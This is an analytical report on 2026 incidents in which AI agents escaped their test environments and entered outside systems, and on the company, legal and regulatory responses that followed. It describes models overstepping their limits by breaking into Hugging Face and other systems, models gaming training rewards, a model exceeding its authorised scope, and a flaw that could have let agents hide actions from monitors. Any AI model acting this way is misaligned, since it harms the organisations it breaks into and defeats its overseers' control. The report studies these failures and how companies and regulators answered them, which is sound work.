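OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting new safety requirements, and launched GPT-6 Astra six days later. The run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay the version that went on sale, but the two-week pause also covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much this delayed the launch. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

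By then, OpenAI was replacing live internet access in training with a stored copy of part of the web. On 20 September, a model used a configuration error to get out of this closed environment and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had its own agents look for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says none of these gave agents an easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

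The September response is the clearest sign that OpenAI's conduct had changed. In June, staff let a test continue after an alarm about agents inside the company's own network. In September, OpenAI stopped frontier training because one model had gained limited access to the internet. The new escape also shows that two months of extra security had not fixed a simple error.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a finished model is expensive, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, since businesses would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

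The restarts came with different conditions, some much clearer than others:

| Activity | Stopped | Restarted | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of the latest models intended for release | For two weeks after the July attack | By 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Before it began | 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
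| OpenAI: frontier reinforcement learning and internal use | 20 September | 1 October | Attempted break-outs by its own agents, then repairs |
| OpenAI: live internet access in frontier training | By 20 September | Still off in late October | Better safeguards, not defined |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | By 31 August | New rules for the organisations that run the tests |
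| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | For several weeks | Mostly by 31 August | A new classifier; some still needed manual review |

OpenAI says it will keep training offline until improvements "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not explain what those improvements would be. Without stated criteria, OpenAI can wait until it is confident, but it can also relax the rule whenever it likes. Its promise to keep attacking its own defences is firmer because, according to a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it has made such attacks part of the safety case it uses to decide whether training can proceed.

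The competition view predicts that a company acting alone would avoid the burden of training offline. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that the safety benefit of cutting whole data centres off from the internet would justify the burden, which he thought would include moving researchers into them. OpenAI chose a less burdensome measure and cut off only the models. Anthropic had also begun to limit its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, so OpenAI was not bearing the burden alone.

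### Anthropic before and after July

Anthropic had started a large security effort in early April, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the effort was not a response to the July incidents. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

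That April, Anthropic also froze changes for about a month to its training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which a model learns by reward. The company was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards.

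Anthropic accepted these burdens before it knew of any break-in by its agents. It was also protecting itself, because Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and the company increasingly depended on its own agents. The incentive view can therefore explain much of the effort.

Anthropic later tested what its checks on training had achieved by training a model on 80 real environments that the checks had identified as vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to escape and attack outside systems, while the company's public models behaved much better. The results support the idea that routine quality control can prevent serious misbehaviour, although Anthropic designed the experiment and judged the results itself.

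The April effort did not cover tests run by outside organisations, which is where the break-ins occurred. In those tests, Anthropic had relied mainly on the environment being closed off from the internet, but in each of the three incidents a configuration mistake had left internet access open. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of the test transcripts afterwards.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is closed before every test, confirm that each task is solvable and watch the model continuously. These steps cost little compared with a lost training run, and Anthropic could have asked for them earlier.

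Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. In a later assessment of the incidents, it admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

In September, according to press reports, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company that delays its models when it finds problems may not need an agreement with its rivals, but only if it searches hard enough to find those problems, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both failed to do.

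### Whether the companies bore real costs or acted late

On a favourable reading, the companies gave up time and computing power when no law required them to. OpenAI stopped frontier training twice within three months and permanently committed substantial resources to monitoring. In August, its head of safety research, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

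Critics can answer that OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the attack, although the method was already available. Its two general pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and it launched a much more powerful model between them. The company was also in legal danger, and slowing down voluntarily may be an easy way to avoid being forced to. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, members of Congress were asking questions, and the legal pressure on developers later included a lawsuit by California.

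Each reading is partly right. A sacrifice is real even if a company makes it out of fear, and the short pauses may have been long enough for the repairs. It would be more useful to know whether the companies would do the same if nobody outside were watching. Launch plans from before July would show how much time OpenAI gave up. Records of every exception to the new monitoring rules would show whether the rules were weakening, especially just before a launch.

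Independent checks on the repairs would help too. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for independent investigations of what causes such incidents, including whether a developer's planned remedies would reliably address those causes. The assessors that OpenAI agreed to admit in November could do some of this work.

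The speed of disclosure offers another clue:

| Incident | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | Around 26 May, within one team | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models enter three outside systems, from April | Between 23 and 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI model gets outside its closed environment | 20 September | Late September |

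OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within about a day of discovering it, but it had little choice, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of openness, because the company found the incidents by searching its own records and published them within a week of starting the search.

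However, Anthropic did not begin that search until two days after OpenAI's announcement, and the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. OpenAI's accident therefore prompted Anthropic to examine its tests, which is encouraging, but Anthropic had not been looking for such failures before.

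The May incident reflects worst on OpenAI, because the company knew about it for more than two months before disclosing it. The team that noticed it may not have understood its importance, so the delay does not prove that anyone hid it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The dates when it discovered each case and told each organisation would be much stronger evidence than its response to Hugging Face, because most of those organisations had probably not gone public first.

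## Whether law and outside inspection change what developers do

A law can make every developer use a safeguard that none would pay for alone. A careful company then has less reason to fear competition from careless rivals. An outside inspector may also notice alarms that nobody at the company reads. After decades of slow progress, laws got American railways to adopt automatic couplers and American drivers to use seat belts. The nuclear operators' institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

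Enforcement changes the inequality used earlier for whether a safety technique pays. It becomes

g + r × L + p × F > c

where F is the penalty for leaving the technique out and p is the chance that the developer has to pay it. Suppose a monitor costs a developer $30 million a year and saves it $10 million. The developer has a financial reason to run the monitor only if the expected penalty is more than $20 million, for example a 50% chance of losing $50 million. A fine of $1 million would not be enough even if the state caught every offender.

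The case for outside inspection in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food or company accounts. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and found that developers ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

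*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators also often get limited time, information and access to models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason not to upset the company. A legal right of access would remove some of that dependence.

### Paperwork, weak methods and large firms

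Opponents of early regulation can accept all this and still expect the rules to do little good. Inspectors tend to check whatever is easiest, and compulsory certification of chemical companies had no detectable effect on their emissions or accidents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company might use a certificate in its defence after an accident, even if the assessor never examined the part that failed.

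A law could also lock in methods that do not work well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers did not know how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex.

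The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI. The blueprint's most important requirements, including outside audits, depend on test methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and will take years to put in place.

Rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. Large firms also have more influence over the rules. OpenAI opposed California's AI safety law, then in August 2026 asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind because its own agents had just attacked Hugging Face. It may also have expected tougher rules to burden smaller rivals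 more.

The objection about paperwork has the best evidence, because researchers have measured similar failures in other industries. The objection about weak methods is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but it applies less to a duty to report accidents or admit inspectors. Lawmakers can largely avoid favouring big firms by exempting small ones, but a small firm may then build a dangerous system with no legal duty to manage the risk.

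### How often companies respond to outside findings

Enforcement would be less necessary if companies reliably acted on problems that outsiders found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies do so. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

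The researchers classified 211 of the findings, fewer than half, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%).

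A company counts as having responded only if it took a specific step to reduce the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It must also have described the step publicly and explicitly linked it to the outside finding.

An undocumented fix therefore counts as no response. Suppose a university team shows that a certain wording gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The study records no response if the company blocks that wording the next day but says nothing, or if it announces better biological safeguards without mentioning the team's finding. The researchers were studying whether outsiders can verify that companies respond, and nobody outside the company could verify either fix.

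Companies sometimes have good reasons not to disclose a fix. Describing it can help attackers find a way round it, and the company's own testers may have found the problem first. The 86% is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how often companies did nothing. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 problems they quietly fixed, but if they fixed half, the share without a fix would be 43%. The definition also doesn't require evidence that a documented step worked, so some of the 25 responses may have achieved little.

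The researchers also found an effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing a problem rarely leads to a visible response. It cannot show that enforcement would work better, because there was almost no enforcement to study. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal procedures for response and follow-up because regulators use them for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper also co-wrote Charnock's paper on wider access for evaluators, so he was not neutral, but other researchers can check his counts against public records.

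*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how enforced follow-up could work. After an adverse finding, the company would send the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers a record of what it had done and why. The verifier would then test the system again to check that the fix worked and had not caused related problems. The company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential details. The company could then prove that it had fixed a fault without revealing details that attackers could use.

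The public would still depend on the verifier's honesty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a company publish detailed reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that the developer cannot block them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR non-public information for a report that it could publish without their approval. Letting developers withdraw before publication might persuade more companies to take part, but they could then suppress the worst findings.

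### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, whereas previously it risked mainly embarrassment.

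The duty applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. Their frameworks must describe how they approach ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. But each company decides what counts as too dangerous and which safeguards it will use.

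Large developers have several other duties:

- They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.
- They must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
- They must publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and justify it.
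- They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

According to the law firm Steptoe, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for raising concerns. The law does not provide for on-site inspections. Before it passed, a California State Assembly analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

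This restraint was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while nobody is sure which rules would work. Companies choose their own methods and disclose the evidence for them, and the state can check their claims. Some of those who worked on or advised the report have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which may have an interest in flexible rules. Still, the approach does not force every company to use today's methods.

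SB 53's duty to report incidents has a large gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it is part of a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI said in its August proposal that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

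### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its promises but not for making weak ones. Suppose one company promises ten tests before each release and carries out nine, while another promises five and carries them all out. The first company may have broken the law, even though it did more testing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise against promising anything beyond the legal minimum.

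OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is consistent with this incentive. OpenAI designed it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including California's. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, covers OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework divides the danger of losing control of a model into three tiers, which OpenAI describes as exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself.

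Having two documents may leave OpenAI's most ambitious promises outside the legal duty to comply. OpenAI could reply that the documents serve different purposes and that it has kept the more demanding one. Calling a method exploratory also makes sense when the science is young.

SB 53 limits this problem in two ways. A company that weakens the framework the law requires must publicly explain the change within 30 days, so critics can at least see it and object. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says elsewhere about how it manages catastrophic risks. Neither rule stops a company from making a modest promise from the start. Perfect compliance would then be weak evidence that the law had an effect, as with the easy treaties that Downs and colleagues described.

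### Alleged breaches of OpenAI's own rules

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has several times accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. An early accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high risk for hacking, and the Midas Project said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place.

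OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when a model could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from unclear wording, unless a court or regulator decides what the rules mean.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project made a broader accusation in September. By their account, OpenAI says in its new framework that it will assess each new model for hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

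OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments of these models under that framework, and had placed Astra at the highest risk level for hacking.

That reply is fairly convincing on hacking, where OpenAI published an assessment under a different name. It is weaker on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. SB 53 also specifically covers loss of control, but not manipulation. The law requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its legal framework. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra, it should have published a summary of the results. If it did not assess the risk, it may have broken its own rules.

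OpenAI could defend itself by citing the framework, in which it says it will estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The accusation comes from a campaigning group and is not a legal finding. Even if a court upheld all three alleged violations and imposed the maximum penalty, the fine would be $3 million. A public ruling that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more.

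Official action against OpenAI came two months later, but it concerned the break-ins by OpenAI's agents and relied on other laws.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this was the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims:

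- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it developed its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This is harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger of OpenAI's testing to anyone with a connected computer outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

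The complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately left out or removed safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its technical report that the agents in the July tests lacked several protections. The court will therefore probably spend less time on whether safeguards were missing than on what OpenAI promised about its research and whether those promises misled anyone.

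Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material and edited documents.

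OpenAI disputes this account. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to deal with misaligned behaviour, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

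Pusateri's point about other labs matters for competition, whatever its weight in court, because rivals with the same problem could gain if a judge restricts only OpenAI's testing. But if OpenAI lost, those rivals would also know that they could face a similar ruling. Other attorneys general are already investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models.

No court has ruled on either claim. The state wants orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or profits gained through misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named defendants responsible, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement to each customer as a separate violation, but orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

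The lawsuit could also reveal internal records, because a court can order a company to produce documents it would not give to a researcher. These might answer some questions that OpenAI's own reports leave open, such as who knew about the early warnings. But the case also gives every developer a reason to say less in public about its safeguards, since a company that has promised little is harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

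### The European Union, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act gives authorities much stronger powers than SB 53 does.

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | The state, mainly from companies' own reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
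| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models; report serious incidents | The European Commission, which can test a model itself or appoint experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; the Commission's powers to enforce them from 2 August 2026 |

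Illinois's law differs from California's mainly in requiring outside audits. A company's claim to have followed its framework is more credible if an independent auditor has checked it. But how well an audit law works depends on whether there are enough competent auditors and on what companies let them see.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Even a 4% chance of the European fine would make the $30 million monitor in the earlier example worthwhile. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which might cost a large developer more than any fine.

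The EU's rules also contain vague terms. Many developers show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what this means in practice. A company could offer limited access for a few days and call it appropriate unless the Commission objects. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will do so.

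A company can use one document to comply with several of these laws. OpenAI's governance framework is both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European code. This avoids duplicated work and could spread the strictest requirements beyond the places that impose them. It could equally lead companies to write one cautious document that satisfies every government and commits them to very little.

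### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The companies pledged to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that the accord signalled no government regulation for now.

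At first it was hard to say when a company would have broken it. On 3 December, the signatories met officials and set some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce internal controls that monitor alignment in critical areas and keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
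- **By 31 January 2027**, each company should have minimum standards for these controls in place. It "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The dates make the accord much easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. Outsiders should be able to tell in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They will not learn from this what the auditor may see, whether it can publish its findings, or whether the controls work. The wording about the board committee is weaker still, because a company could miss the date and truthfully say it had aimed to meet it.

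The government could still put pressure on a company that ignored the accord, for example by criticising it publicly. Members of Congress are also debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, so companies may keep to the accord in the hope of avoiding a law. Companies with that motive could lose interest in the accord if the bill fails.

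### Changes that can be traced to law

The spread of text watermarks is the clearest effect of law on a safety technique so far. OpenAI limited its watermark to the European Union, where the law required one. It would have had little reason to do so if customer demand or technical progress had prompted the watermark. A legal duty can therefore overcome commercial reluctance, at least when the technique is cheap and a regulator can check that it is present.

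OpenAI's governance framework also stems from law, since the company says it wrote the document to explain how it meets its legal obligations. This changed what OpenAI publishes, but the missing risk tiers are a reason not to assume that its conduct changed too. Legal investigation has also brought out some new information. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

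Other important changes had different causes, or causes that outsiders cannot separate:

- OpenAI extended its monitoring and paused training after the Hugging Face attack but months before California sued. Fear of legal trouble may have contributed, but so would the attack itself and the damage to its reputation.
- OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it. The company had such a framework long before SB 53, so it might have done the same without the law.
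- Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded assessors after Amodei's public appeal. No law required this, though both companies may have hoped to influence future laws.

SB 53 will supply some of the missing evidence. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If developers start reporting incidents that nobody had heard of, the law will have improved disclosure. An empty summary would be harder to interpret, because the law defines critical incidents so narrowly that a company could lose control of its agents many times without having to report it.

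New York's law takes effect in the same month and could provide a partial comparison, but the large developers must already follow California's rules, so it would be hard to attribute a change in their conduct to New York's law alone. Comparing companies on either side of California's $500 million threshold would be more informative if more than a handful of companies trained models with that much computing power. For now, the best comparisons are likely to come from safeguards that a company uses in one jurisdiction but not another, as OpenAI did with its watermark.
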